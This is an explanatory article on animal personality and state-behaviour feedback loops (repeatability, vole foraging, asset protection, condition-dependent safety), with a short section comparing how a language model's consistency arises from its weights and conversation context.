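# State-dependent personality: feedback between internal state and behaviour in animals, and the comparison with language models

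## What personality and state mean in animals, and what a language model carries from one reply to the next

Behavioural ecologists use the term animal personality for differences in behaviour between individuals of one species that persist over time or across situations. The term comes by analogy from human psychology. Some sticklebacks attack intruders harder than their neighbours do, and still do so weeks later. Some explanations attribute this consistency to the animal's state, such as its energy reserves, size, skill or social position. An animal's state affects which actions benefit it, and those actions can in turn change its state. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also tend to keep a recognisable manner from one reply to the next, so one can ask what explains their consistency too.

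Consistent behaviour in animals is puzzling because behaviour should be their most changeable trait. A stickleback can break off an attack in a second, far faster than it can grow. *Animal personality and state–behaviour feedbacks* (Sih, Mathot and colleagues, 2014) starts from the premise that behaviour could in principle be infinitely flexible. An animal that adjusted perfectly to each situation would attack or hide depending on which was more beneficial at the time, whatever it had done the week before.

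Real animals are stickier than that. Wolf (2009), in *Adaptive Individual Differences*, goes back to Huntingford's 1976 study of male three-spined sticklebacks, in which the rank order of aggression towards territorial intruders held throughout the breeding cycle and against different kinds of intruder. The more aggressive males were also bolder towards a predator outside the breeding cycle. Great tits show something similar: a bird that explores a new object faster than another tends to be faster several weeks later too. Wolf does not find it surprising that individuals differ at all, since accidents of development or luck in finding food would see to that. But accidental differences should be uncorrelated from one week to the next and from one situation to another, and these are not. (The link between boldness and aggression is not universal, even in sticklebacks. Populations under strong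 predation have it and populations in safe waters do not.)

### Repeatability

To put a number on this consistency, researchers observe the same individuals more than once and work out how much of the variation lies between them. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, give the standard formula:

R = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

V_among is the variance among individuals, which measures how far apart their averages lie, and V_within is the variance within individuals, which measures how far each one departs from its own average over time. Repeatability, R, is therefore the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It is 0 when there are no such differences and 1 when individuals differ and each one never changes its behaviour.

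Suppose three fish bite an intruder 20, 25 and 30 times per trial on average. Treated as a sample from a larger population, those averages have a variance of 25. If each fish typically strays from its own average by 2 bites (a variance of 4), repeatability is 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, and the order of the three seldom changes between trials. If each typically strays by 6.5 bites (a variance of about 42), repeatability drops to 0.37, even though the averages are the same. If that variation follows a bell curve, the fish that averages 20 then bites more than the fish that averages 25 in roughly three trials out of ten.

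The second case is the realistic one. Bell and her co-authors gathered 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species, leaving out domesticated and zoo animals, and the average was 0.37. That is firm evidence that personality exists and that it accounts for a modest share of the variation in behaviour. Laskowski, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, point out that individual identity leaves the other 0.63 unexplained. Some of that is measurement error, and some is the animals' response to circumstances the researchers did not record. So when biologists write that individuals "keep their rank order", they mean a tendency that shows up over many observations.

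Repeatability also varies widely around the average. In Bell and colleagues' data, mating behaviour, habitat choice and aggression were among the most repeatable behaviours, while activity, mate preference and migration were among the least. Individual species do not always follow that ranking. *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, a study that followed 118 wild estuarine crocodiles for ten years, reports a repeatability of 0.37 for daily activity and 0.13 for sociability. Among male elephants, according to *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, individual identity accounted for 0.14 of the variation in aggression, less than the 0.27 accounted for by the social event at which observers watched the animals.

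If state drives behaviour, repeatability should be higher over short intervals, because an animal's hunger, size, condition and dominance are likely to be similar in two observations made close together. In the meta-analysis, Bell and colleagues did find higher repeatability when less than a year separated the observations, but only after they removed two unusually large studies, one of fruit flies and one of kestrels. Even with those studies removed, the result is ambiguous, because different genes may influence the same behaviour at different ages, which would also make repeatability fall as the interval grows.

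Repeatability measures relative consistency, so all the voles in a field may grow more cautious when a hawk appears and still keep their order from boldest to shyest. Repeatability also depends on what the researchers correct for. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues show in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that statistically correcting for a lasting attribute of the things being compared removes part of the variance between them. So if large animals are bold because they are large, a study that corrects for body size will report less personality than one that does not, though neither is wrong because they measure different things.

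The split between the two kinds of variance also applies to correlations between behaviours. If the animals that are most aggressive on average are also the most active on average, the two behaviours have an among-individual correlation. If a single animal is more active on the days when it is more aggressive, perhaps because it is hungry then, they have a within-individual correlation. Laskowski and colleagues stress that the two correlations are independent, and that one can even be positive while the other is negative.

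### State

State has a technical meaning here, wider than the everyday one. *A framework for the functional analysis of behaviour* (Houston and McNamara, 1988) defines it to include even the information an animal has about its surroundings. In this framework, an action can add to an animal's reproductive success directly, as mating does, or indirectly, by changing the animal's state and so its later prospects. Later authors have settled on a similar working definition, in which state is any feature of an individual or its surroundings that changes the benefits and drawbacks of its actions.

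McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, show how state enters a decision with the example of a vole under cover. The vole can stay put, or it can come out for a piece of food and risk a predator. Let x be its energy reserves, e the energy in the food and z the chance that a predator kills it if it comes out. It burns one unit of energy either way. Write V(x) for the number of surviving offspring the vole can expect from the next moment onwards if it then has reserves x. Coming out is the better choice when

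V(x + e − 1) − V(x − 1) > z · V(x + e − 1)

The left side is the value of the meal, counted in future offspring. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by the number of future offspring the vole would lose by dying. In many settings each extra unit of reserves is worth less than the one before, so as reserves rise the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The vole should therefore come out when its reserves are below a certain threshold and stay hidden when they are above it. The more dangerous the open ground, the lower the threshold. An observer could see one bold vole and one shy vole even if both had the same genes and followed the same rule, because the shy one had eaten and the bold one had not.

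States differ in how easily they change. Sex is fixed for life in most animals, and adult body size is slow or difficult to change. Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, give the example of dung beetles and bees in which large males fight for mates and small males sneak matings. Other states, which biologists call labile, change quickly. An animal's energy reserves can change within hours, and its experience of a situation changes each time it meets that situation.

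States can also be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic states belong to the animal itself, such as fat reserves, hormone levels and metabolic rate. Extrinsic states belong to its surroundings, and Sih and colleagues include local population density, the behaviour of social partners, and nearby predators and parasites. The elephants' social events would also be extrinsic. An extrinsic state can be as stable as an intrinsic one. Wolf and his co-authors mention human professions, which people could change in principle but mostly keep because changing means retraining.

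State appeals to theorists partly because a single state can affect many decisions. Low reserves may make it worthwhile both to forage near a predator and to fight over food, in which case boldness and aggression will occur together without any special mechanism linking them. But explaining differences in behaviour by differences in state leaves the differences in state to be explained. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, take from Wolf and Weissing (2010) two questions that any such explanation has to answer.

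The first question is why individuals differ in state to begin with. Some differences arise by chance, as when one animal finds a rich patch of food and another picks up a parasite. Selection can also maintain differences. In a foraging flock, some birds search for food and others exploit what the searchers find. Exploiting becomes less beneficial as more birds do it, so both roles can persist. Dingemanse and Wolf criticise several published models, with some justification, for assuming the differences in state rather than explaining them.

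The second question is why the differences last. Differences in sex or body size persist because these states are difficult or impossible to change. It is much harder to explain why differences in labile states would last. A hungry vole comes out and feeds, its reserves rise, and soon it has no more reason to take risks than its well-fed neighbour. The bold vole and the shy vole should therefore become alike, unless something keeps their states different. The leading candidate is a feedback in which behaviour maintains the state that produced it, as when practice at a task makes the task easier to repeat.

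### What a language model carries

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get differently worded answers.

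The calculation depends on numbers called weights, and a typical modern model has billions of them. To set the weights during training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. Further training on examples of good replies and on ratings of the model's own attempts turns the text predictor into an assistant with a characteristic manner. After training, the weights do not change during a conversation, and every user of that model gets the same weights. If the developer trains the model further, the result is a new set of weights and in effect a new version.

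Everything else that influences a reply is in the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys the model. A bank might use it to require short, formal answers and forbid investment advice. Most users never see the system prompt. The conversation history comes next, with the user's earlier messages and the model's replies, followed by the newest message.

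At every turn, the software gives the language model the whole conversation so far, and the model computes its reply from that text. Unlike a person, the model carries no separate memory of the conversation from one turn to the next. Many systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, but those results are fully determined by the text and the model's weights. If someone deletes a paragraph from the history, the model computes its next reply without it. When a conversation exceeds the maximum context length, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest part.

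Some products add stored memory, using separate software that saves notes or files from one conversation and puts them into the context of a later one. When a chatbot asks how last month's job interview went, it is usually because a note about the interview is in its context, not because its weights have changed. In many products, the user can find and delete that note.

A language model carries its weights and the text of the conversation from one reply to the next. The weights stay the same for every user, but the text grows with each exchange, and the model writes part of it. Suppose a user asks for blunt criticism and gets it for twenty replies in a row. The weights may favour bluntness anyway, in which case the model would also be blunt in a new conversation with no instructions. Or the bluntness may depend on the request and the twenty blunt replies in the history, somewhat as an animal's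 boldness may depend on a labile state that its own behaviour keeps renewing. The question that connects the animal research to language models is how much of a model's consistency comes from each source, and whether the model's own replies help to maintain it.

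## How feedback makes individuals diverge or converge

A hungry vole takes a risk to feed, and once fed it no longer has that reason to take risks. Biologists call this loop a negative feedback. In *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare*, Montalcini, Driver and Mendl (2025) call a feedback positive if a change in state alters behaviour in a way that pushes state further in the same direction, and negative if the altered behaviour pushes state back. Voles would show positive feedback if well-fed ones escaped predators more easily. The well-fed voles could then forage in the open more safely and stay well fed, while thin voles hid and stayed thin.

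Sih and colleagues argue that lasting differences between individuals can arise without a slow-changing state such as body size. Energy reserves and boldness can both change quickly, but if each reinforces the other, both can stay stable for far longer than either would alone.

Under this argument, even a small accidental difference between animals could be enough to produce personality, because the feedback loop enlarges it, as Dingemanse and Wolf also point out. The argument also implies that personality should be absent where behaviour reverses state, because even large differences between animals should soon disappear there.

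### The loop in two equations

Sih and colleagues write the loop as a pair of equations. Let s(t) be an animal's state at step t and b(t) its behaviour, with 0 standing for an average animal in both cases. Without the terms for chance, the equations are

s(t) = s(t − 1) + g · b(t − 1)

b(t) = h · s(t)

Here g is the effect of behaviour on state, and h is the effect of state on behaviour. An animal's current state is its previous state plus whatever its last action added or took away. Its behaviour depends only on its current state, so any consistency in behaviour must come from its state.

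Putting the second equation into the first gives

s(t) = (1 + L) · s(t − 1), where L = g · h

Each step therefore multiplies both an animal's distance from the average and the gap between any two animals by 1 + L. The gap grows if L is positive and shrinks if L is between −1 and 0.

Whether individuals diverge or converge depends on the sign of the product of the two effects, so two negative effects produce positive feedback. Suppose that animals in a high state take fewer risks, and that taking risks lowers state. Cautious animals then stay in a high state while reckless ones stay in a low state. They diverge as they would if both effects were positive, except that a high state goes with caution instead of boldness. The hungry vole has one effect of each sign, since low reserves make it bolder and boldness raises its reserves, so the feedback is negative and individuals converge.

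In the example Sih and colleagues use, the two animals start with states of +0.1 and −0.1, and both effects have size 0.3. If both effects are positive, the first animal's behaviour is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which adds 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 to its state and brings it to 0.109. The second animal's state goes to −0.109. Each further step multiplies both states by 1.09, so after 20 steps the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 1.12. If one effect is negative, each step multiplies the states by 0.91, and the gap shrinks to about 0.03 after 20 steps.

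L is the product of the two effects, so halving both from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts it to a quarter. The gap after 20 steps is then 0.31 instead of 1.12.

The timing of an event also matters. If a chance event adds 0.01 to an animal's state at the start, that difference grows to 0.056 after 20 steps under the positive loop but shrinks to 0.0015 under the negative loop. Sih and colleagues conclude that sensitive periods, the stages of development in which experience has lasting effects, may result from positive feedback rather than being a fixed feature of how animals grow up.

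Very strong negative feedback makes an animal overshoot the average. If L is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.5, so an animal above the average lands below it at the next step. If L is below −2, the swings get wider each time. Sih and colleagues mention that negative loops can produce cycles or even chaos, though chaos requires curved effects, which these equations do not have. An animal in such a loop would keep changing between bold and shy, so it would not have a personality in the biologists' sense.

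### Why divergence stops

If the positive loop ran without limit, the gap of 0.2 would grow to about 1,100 after 100 steps. Stamps and Biro (2023), in *Time‐specific convergence and divergence in individual differences in behavior*, point out that all positive-feedback models have this problem unless they include a further assumption, and that almost no one believes divergence continues forever. Sih and colleagues accept the point and suggest several reasons why divergence would end.

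Both state and behaviour have upper and lower limits. For example, a vole's fat reserves cannot fall below zero, and the most time it can spend foraging is all of it.

Animals may also be able to change a behaviour only during a certain stage of development. If that stage ends after 20 steps, the gap stays at 1.12. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by Frankenhuis and Panchanathan in which such a stage arises without being built in. In the model, a young animal does best to spend its early steps finding out whether its surroundings are safe or dangerous before committing to a trait such as speed or armour.

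The effects may also level off. An extra gram of fat could make a thin vole much bolder but leave a fat vole no bolder. The feedback then weakens as the animals diverge, and each settles into a state where the opposing effects on it balance.

Which of these is responsible affects whether the difference can recover from a disturbance. An animal at a ceiling is still in the loop, so if an illness temporarily lowers its state, the loop can bring it back up. If a developmental window has closed, the difference may remain, but the loop will not restore it after a disturbance.

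Feedback that levels off can also give an animal more than one stable state. Montalcini and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary pig whose mood depends on the balance of threats and treats in its pen. Only a good mood is stable when nearly everything is a treat, and only a bad mood is stable when nearly everything is a threat. In between, both are stable, and the pig stays in whichever mood it already had. The mood changes abruptly at a tipping point, and if a few added threats push the pig into a bad mood, removing them may not restore the good one. Real animals with this kind of feedback could keep a personality long after its original cause had gone, but Montalcini and colleagues know of no research on such tipping points within individual animals.

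Animals can also converge at one stage of life and diverge at another. Stamps and Biro describe male mosquitofish that are either silver or black. As adolescents, the two kinds became almost identical in how readily they fled from adult females, but after they matured they became very different. One possible explanation is that females treat young males of both colours alike but treat adult males differently depending on their colour.

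Divergence alone does not prove positive feedback. Stamps and Biro report that the rankings of advanced chess players moved apart over decades, even when the number of games played was the same. This could happen simply because some players have a higher limit to their skill than others. If positive feedback is the cause, an individual's state and behaviour should also change together while the divergence is happening.

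### When states fade by themselves

The equations also assume that differences in state last without feedback. In that case L is 0 and the multiplier is 1, so an animal that starts above the average stays exactly as far above it forever. For a labile state, this assumes away the problem that feedback is meant to solve, which is that differences would otherwise fade as animals burn fat, clear infections and lose skills they do not practise.

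Sih and colleagues have no term for this in their equations, but it is simple to add one. The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose that at each step a fraction d of an animal's distance from the average disappears by itself. The first equation becomes

s(t) = (1 − d) · s(t − 1) + g · b(t − 1)

and the multiplier becomes 1 − d + L. The table gives the results for a starting gap of 0.2, with effects of size 0.3 wherever there is a loop.

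| Decay per step (d) | Loop (L) | Multiplier | Gap after 20 steps | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.09 | 1.09 | 1.12 | doubles every 8 steps |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | stays the same |
| 0 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.03 | halves every 7.3 steps |
| 0.10 | +0.09 | 0.99 | 0.16 | halves every 69 steps |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | halves every 6.6 steps |
| 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.003 | halves every 3.3 steps |

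With a decay of 10% per step, the loop that drove the animals apart is slightly too weak to do so, but it greatly slows their convergence. The difference now takes 69 steps to halve, compared with 6.6 without feedback. If a step is a day, a researcher who retests the animals after a month will find about three quarters of the original difference, rather than the 4% that would remain without feedback.

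Positive feedback can prolong differences without widening them. It widens them only if L is greater than d, and a small increase in the effects can be enough to raise L above d. Raising both effects from 0.30 to 0.32 lifts L to 0.102 and the multiplier to just above 1. So a researcher who shows that state affects behaviour and that behaviour affects state in the same direction has not shown that the animals will diverge, because divergence also depends on how fast the state fades when behaviour doesn't maintain it.

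Feedback too weak to drive animals apart can still let chance differences among them accumulate. Suppose each animal's state gets a small random push up or down at every step. If the multiplier is m, the variance among animals eventually settles at the variance of the pushes divided by 1 − m². That is about 5 times the variance of the pushes when m is 0.90, and about 50 times when m is 0.99. Animals therefore differ much more when m is 0.99, even though the feedback slowly shrinks any existing difference between two of them.

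### What decides the sign of the loop

So far we have assumed the signs of g and h. In *Developmental feedbacks and the emergence of individuality*, Ehlman, Scherer and Wolf (2022) asked when natural selection would favour a positive loop and when a negative one, using a model in which young animals have to specialise before they know what kind of environment they are in.

Each animal spends its whole development in one of two possible environments, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Development takes 20 steps. At every step the animal receives a cue that points to the right environment 55% of the time. It updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It then moves one increment towards one of two specialisations, each of which is useful in only one of the environments. Ehlman and colleagues suggest thinking of the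 specialisations as two foraging techniques. The animal's behaviour is the technique it chooses at a given step, and its state is the amount of practice it has had with each.

Each of these cues is correct only 55% of the time, so the first one moves the animal's estimate from 0.50 to 0.55 or 0.45. A typical animal gets 11 correct cues and 9 misleading ones, and ends development only about 60% sure of the truth. About one animal in four gets more misleading cues than correct ones.

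The animal's reproductive success depends on how many of its 20 steps suited its actual environment. Ehlman and colleagues worked out its best choices by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. For every possible combination of practice and belief at step 20, they calculated which choice gave the higher expected success. They used those results to do the same for step 19, and so on back to the first step. They then simulated populations of animals that followed the resulting rules.

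The best choice depends on whether practice brings increasing or diminishing returns. For example, an animal might have one step left after taking 12 steps towards the first technique and 7 towards the second. If success is the square of the number of steps that suit the environment, each extra step is worth more than the one before. A 13th step in the first technique adds 169 − 144 = 25 if the animal is in the first environment, and an 8th step in the second technique adds 64 − 49 = 15 if it is in the second environment. The animal should therefore choose the first technique whenever it thinks the probability of the first environment is above 15/40, or 0.375, even if it now thinks the second environment is somewhat more likely.

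Now suppose that success is the square root of the number of suitable steps, so that each extra step is worth less than the one before. The same animal should choose the first technique only if the probability is above 0.56. If every step is worth the same, the threshold is 0.5 regardless of what the animal has practised. (Squares and square roots are simply convenient examples of curves that bend up and down.)

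Ehlman and colleagues found the same pattern throughout development. With accelerating returns, the more steps an animal had taken in one direction, the less evidence it needed to take another. This is a positive feedback between behaviour and state, which the modellers did not have to assume. Animals specialised early, and the population split into two groups, even though some members of opposite groups had quite similar beliefs about their environment. With diminishing returns, animals needed more and more evidence to continue in the same direction, so they often switched, and most ended up close to the average. With linear returns, there was no feedback, because practice accumulated without influencing the next choice.

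For feedback to create the two groups, the animals also had to make different choices early on. In the model, misleading cues cause these differences. When the cues are reliable, most animals in an environment start in the same direction, so feedback has few differences to amplify. The contrast between the two kinds of population was greatest when the cues had a reliability of 0.5, which gives an animal no reason to prefer either technique at the first step. If success is the square of the number of suitable steps, making the same choice at all 20 steps gives an average of 200 (400 half the time and nothing otherwise), while dividing the steps equally between the techniques gives 100. If success is the square root of that number, dividing the steps gives 3.2, while repeating the first choice gives an average of only 2.2.

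The two populations had about the same average degree of specialisation. A biologist who compared only the averages could therefore mistake a mixture of opposite specialists for a population of similar generalists.

This improves on the simple equations because it gives a testable condition for each sign. Animals should end up much alike when a skill brings benefits after a little practice, and should diverge when the benefits come only after long practice. The main weakness, which Ehlman and colleagues acknowledge, is that an animal can never undo a step, so skill does not fade and the model has no equivalent of the decay rate d. The model therefore explains lasting differences in skill better than lasting differences in something like energy reserves, which an animal can gain and lose in a day. It also has only two environments and two directions of development.

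### Two types or a continuum

Both approaches still have to explain why animals don't split into two distinct types. Sih and colleagues note that feedback in its simplest form should produce this split, and they list what prevents it as an open question. Biologists usually measure boldness and aggression on a continuous scale and expect to find animals all along it, with many near the middle.

The pair of equations multiplies every animal's distance from the average by the same number, so it widens the distribution of states without changing its shape or creating types. If the starting states follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after 20 steps of the positive loop they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.56. Sih and colleagues' illustration has two types because the animals began at two values.

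Distinct types appear when something limits the divergence. Suppose that the effects of state on behaviour and of behaviour on state are both 0.4, that decay is 0.10 and that behaviour cannot go beyond 0.2 in either direction. Small differences at first grow by 6% per step. Once an animal's behaviour reaches the upper limit, each step adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to its state while decay removes a tenth of the state, so the state settles at 0.8. Animals that start at 0.01 and 0.3 both end up there, while all those that start below the average end up at −0.8, so differences remain between the two groups but not within them.

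Other theoretical work on personality has also produced discrete types. *An Age-Structured Approach to Modelling Behavioural Variation Maintained by Life-History Trade-Offs* describes a simulation by Wolf and co-authors in which a population came to consist of very thorough explorers and superficial ones. The two types also differed in boldness and aggressiveness, and mutants with other strategies could not displace them.

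Feedback could still produce a continuum if individuals have different limits. In the last example, animals whose behaviour can reach 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 settle at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 respectively, so each group spreads out. The variation within a group is then explained by the differences in limits, which themselves need explaining. A continuum could also remain if development ends before many animals reach a limit, because the population then keeps its stretched bell curve.

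The feedback loop may also be weaker than the decay. Chance then keeps moving the animals apart while their differences slowly fade, and if the random pushes follow a bell curve, the population will too. This would fit the view in *Gradual development and chance beget individuality*, by Ehlman, McNamara and colleagues, that animals build up their behaviour gradually through learning and experience. Repeatability would also fall as the time between tests grows, which fits the tentative pattern in Bell and colleagues' meta-analysis.

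It is also unclear how often real populations form a continuum. According to *Variation in personality can substitute for social feedback in coordinated animal movements*, personality can be binary or continuous depending on the trait, and biologists know little about how it is distributed within groups. Two clear peaks in a trait's distribution would suggest strong feedback with a limit, though genes or sex could also produce them. A single peak would be evidence against strong feedback of this kind, but compatible with weaker feedback that only makes differences last longer.

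## Which animal states can sustain the feedback

The vole's state can affect its choice between feeding and hiding in three ways. A meal is worth more to a thin vole, a strong vole is harder to catch, and a vole with good breeding prospects loses more if it is killed. Biologists have developed each of these effects into a theory of personality. The theories differ on whether the animal in the better state should be bolder, and therefore on whether feeding in the open will widen or narrow the gap in state between two animals.

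### Energy reserves

Biologists call a hungry vole's willingness to take risks starvation avoidance. The feedback is negative because boldness helps the vole find food, and eating reduces its need to take risks. Lean animals should therefore be bold only until they have rebuilt their reserves.

Rands and colleagues showed in a 2003 model that foraging in company can prevent a leaner animal from catching up with a fatter one. Two animals share a refuge, and each repeatedly chooses between staying inside and going out to feed at some risk from predators. Their energy reserves differ only by chance, and foraging together is safer or more productive than foraging alone. In Dingemanse and Wolf's summary of the model, the leaner animal leaves the refuge first and returns last. The fatter animal can then join it outside and get the benefits of company.

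The leaner animal takes more risks but does not catch up. Sih and colleagues explain that the fatter animal always feeds as part of a pair, and so feeds more efficiently, while the leaner one spends some of its time outside alone. The feedback continues only if this extra time brings in too little food to close the gap, so that the leaner animal stays lean and keeps leading. An observer could easily mistake it for the more confident of the two, although it leads only because it is hungrier.

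The model predicts that the roles will disappear if the animals have to feed separately, because each would then go out when hungry and rest when full. Dingemanse and Wolf describe the differences as stable in the short term, so the model is better suited to explaining which animal leads a pair in a given week than a personality that lasts for years.

Reserves can also affect how much effort an animal puts into finding out where food is, which behavioural ecologists call sampling. A bird that inspects a poor patch is not eating at a good one, but sampling allows it to switch patches when the best one changes. Mathot and Dall modelled sampling under the risk of starvation in 2013, and Sih and colleagues report that the feedback can be positive or negative.

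Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of energy to survive the night, and inspecting a new patch uses 3 units if it finds nothing. One bird has 4 units in reserve and another has 1. If the familiar patch supplies 11 units by dusk, both birds will survive by staying there. The fatter bird can also explore safely, since an unsuccessful search would leave it with 12 units, but the leaner bird would end up with 9 and die. So only the fatter bird explores and finds better food, which makes the feedback positive.

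If the familiar patch supplies just 8 units, the choices reverse. The fatter bird will have 12 units if it stays and only 9 if it explores without success, so it should stay. The leaner bird will die if it stays, so it has to explore. If it succeeds, its reserves rise and the difference between the two birds shrinks. Differences in how much birds explore should therefore last where starvation is unlikely and fade where it is common.

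Good condition may also bring advantages that outlast a single meal. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* cites young meerkats, which spent more time learning to forage when they were in good condition and became more efficient foragers. This advantage could offset the tendency of hungry animals to catch up.

### Assets

An animal's assets, or residual reproductive value, are the offspring it can still expect to have. It loses all of them if it dies, so an animal with more assets should accept less risk for the same reward. Clark named this the asset-protection principle in 1994.

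In 2007 Wolf and three co-authors used the principle to explain why boldness and aggression often occur together. The animals in their model live for two years and can breed at the end of each. An animal that explores thoroughly in its first year is more likely to have a good resource in its second, but less likely to breed in its first. In simulations, the population split into thorough and superficial explorers. Superficial explorers breed on poor resources in both years, while thorough explorers miss the first year and breed on a good resource in the second. Each kind of resource yields less when more animals use it, so either type does better when it is rare, and both persist.

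The simplest version of the model has no sexes, so in a stable population each animal leaves one offspring on average. Superficial explorers have half of their offspring in each year, and thorough explorers have all of theirs in the second. Between the two breeding seasons, a thorough explorer therefore has assets of 1 and a superficial explorer has assets of 0.5.

At this point an animal may have a chance to feed near a predator. If it is bold, it gains food worth 0.1 offspring but has a 10% chance of dying. A bold superficial explorer can expect 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.54 offspring, more than the 0.5 it would get by hiding. A bold thorough explorer can expect 0.9 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it would get by hiding. Superficial explorers should therefore be bold and thorough explorers shy, although the food and the predator are the same for both.

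Similarly, in a fight, an aggressive animal takes a resource worth 0.1 offspring from a peaceful one, but when two aggressive animals meet, the loser has a 50% chance of dying. With these values, aggression stops being worthwhile for a thorough explorer once about 20% of its opponents are aggressive, and for a superficial explorer once about 40% are.

In the simulations, superficial explorers evolved to be both bold and aggressive, and thorough explorers evolved to be neither, even though separate genes controlled the two traits and selection could have produced bold but peaceful animals. When many genes with small effects controlled each trait, the population formed a continuum instead of two types, but boldness and aggression were still correlated, with an average correlation of 0.65 over ten simulations.

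The same reasoning should apply wherever animals differ in assets such as rank or territory. It should also apply to other dangerous activities, such as guarding a nest or displaying conspicuously to attract a mate.

Wolf reprints two published criticisms of the model. Massol and Crochet argued in 2008 that a population of similar animals would split into two types only if the trade-off between exploring and early breeding was fairly mild. Wolf and his co-authors replied with 1,100 further simulations, covering a wide range of trade-offs and starting points, and two types appeared in all the simulations. Massol and Crochet had assumed that mutations are rare and small, whereas the simulations allowed an occasional large one. The split therefore depends on large mutations when the trade-off is steep.

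The other criticism matters more for feedback. McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues argued in *Evolution of animal personalities* (2007) that asset protection makes individuals more alike over time. Animals with few assets take risks and, if they survive, gain assets to protect, while animals with many assets avoid risks and gain little.

Suppose, using the model's numbers, that a superficial explorer has repeated chances to feed near the predator and adds each gain of 0.1 to its assets. The risk is worth taking as long as its assets are below 0.9. It reaches that level after four successful risks, which it has about a two in three chance of surviving, and then has no more reason to be bold than to hide. Its assets are now almost as high as a thorough explorer's, and the difference in behaviour has nearly gone.

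McElreath and colleagues saw two ways for the difference to last. An animal might not live long enough to accumulate much, or its early decisions might matter so much that later gains hardly change its prospects. They thought neither explanation fitted long-lived animals with stable personalities, such as humans.

They also found that the link between boldness and aggression could disappear if one activity was much more important than the other. If a future fight offers far more than a meal does now, every animal should hide from the predator to survive until the fight. Superficial explorers are then still the more aggressive type, but they are no bolder than the others.

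Wolf and his co-authors replied that assets can create negative feedback, but they disputed how often this happens. They argued mainly that many rewards are not assets. If a superficial explorer uses the extra food to produce offspring immediately, its expected future reproduction stays at 0.5, and it has as much reason to be bold next time. The feedback could be positive if risky behaviour brings immediate offspring while caution improves future prospects. For instance, a bold animal that picks up parasites while feeding might see its assets fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and become more willing to take risks.

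They also objected that McElreath and colleagues had increased the number of risky encounters in a long life but not the number of decisions that create assets. An animal may choose repeatedly between breeding now and investing in later breeding, and these choices can rebuild differences in assets that risk-taking has eroded. They accepted that some animals do change, such as hover wasps, which become cautious once they are close to inheriting the breeding position in their nest.

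The reply is persuasive about the conditions but less so about the original model, in which assets differ because of a single early decision. In later work, also in Wolf's thesis, van Doorn and the others examined the conditions mathematically. An earlier risk can make an animal more careful by giving it future benefits to protect, or more reckless by shortening its expected life, which leaves it with less to lose. They found that the second effect tends to be stronger when risky decisions bring quick benefits and part of the danger comes later. Risk-takers then keep taking risks and die young, while cautious animals become steadily more cautious.

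In another simulation, the animals began with no differences in assets. About 24,000 animals competed for 3,000 good territories. Each animal either waited for a good territory or settled immediately for a poor one. It also foraged either among predators or in vegetation that was safer but exposed it to parasites. The predators mainly killed small, young animals, while the parasites were equally dangerous at every age. Over about 4,000 generations, the choice to wait became almost perfectly correlated with the choice to forage among predators. Animals that survived their dangerous youth could expect a long life, which made a good territory worth waiting for. Animals that waited and foraged among predators left about 5% more offspring than those that waited but foraged cautiously.

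The simulation shows that one decision can make another more worthwhile even when all the animals start with the same assets. But each animal makes each choice only once, so the simulation is weaker evidence for a loop that maintains behaviour from week to week.

### Condition and safety

So far, being in a better state has mostly been a reason for caution, but it can be a reason for boldness if strong animals are better at escaping predators or fighting them off. Biologists call this state-dependent safety, and Luttbeg and Sih included it in a 2010 model. As with voles that stay well fed because they escape predators easily, the feedback is positive if strength makes foraging less dangerous and bold animals gain more strength than shy ones.

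In this loop, hiding is the weak animal's best option because going out would probably make things worse, even though hiding also keeps the animal weak. The weak animal should be consistently shy, unlike the lean animal in Rands and colleagues' pairs.

The model in *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* predicted that feedback between state and behaviour would produce the most variation in personality at intermediate combinations of predation and food.

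A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a strong animal and a weak one can each expect one future offspring, and predators are four times as likely to catch the weak one. An animal should come out to feed if the meal is worth more than its chance of being killed multiplied by the future offspring it would lose.

| Surroundings | Value of a meal, in offspring | Chance of death if strong | Chance of death if weak | Which animal feeds |
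|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few predators | 0.05 | 0.5% | 2% | both |
| More predators | 0.05 | 2% | 8% | only the strong one |
| Many predators | 0.05 | 8% | 32% | neither |
| Many predators, rich food | 0.20 | 8% | 32% | only the strong one |

Strong and weak animals differ in boldness only where the danger is acceptable to the strong but too great for the weak. When there are few predators, the danger is acceptable to both, and when there are many, strength gives too little protection to make it acceptable. Better food makes more danger acceptable, so food and predation have to be considered together.

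Safety can also affect how animals respond to warnings. Dingemanse and Wolf describe a model in which animals receive an unreliable signal that a predator is near. Large animals always forage, small ones never do, and those of intermediate size forage unless they detect the signal. The model accounts for the differences in behaviour but not for their persistence, because it does not explain why the animals keep their sizes.

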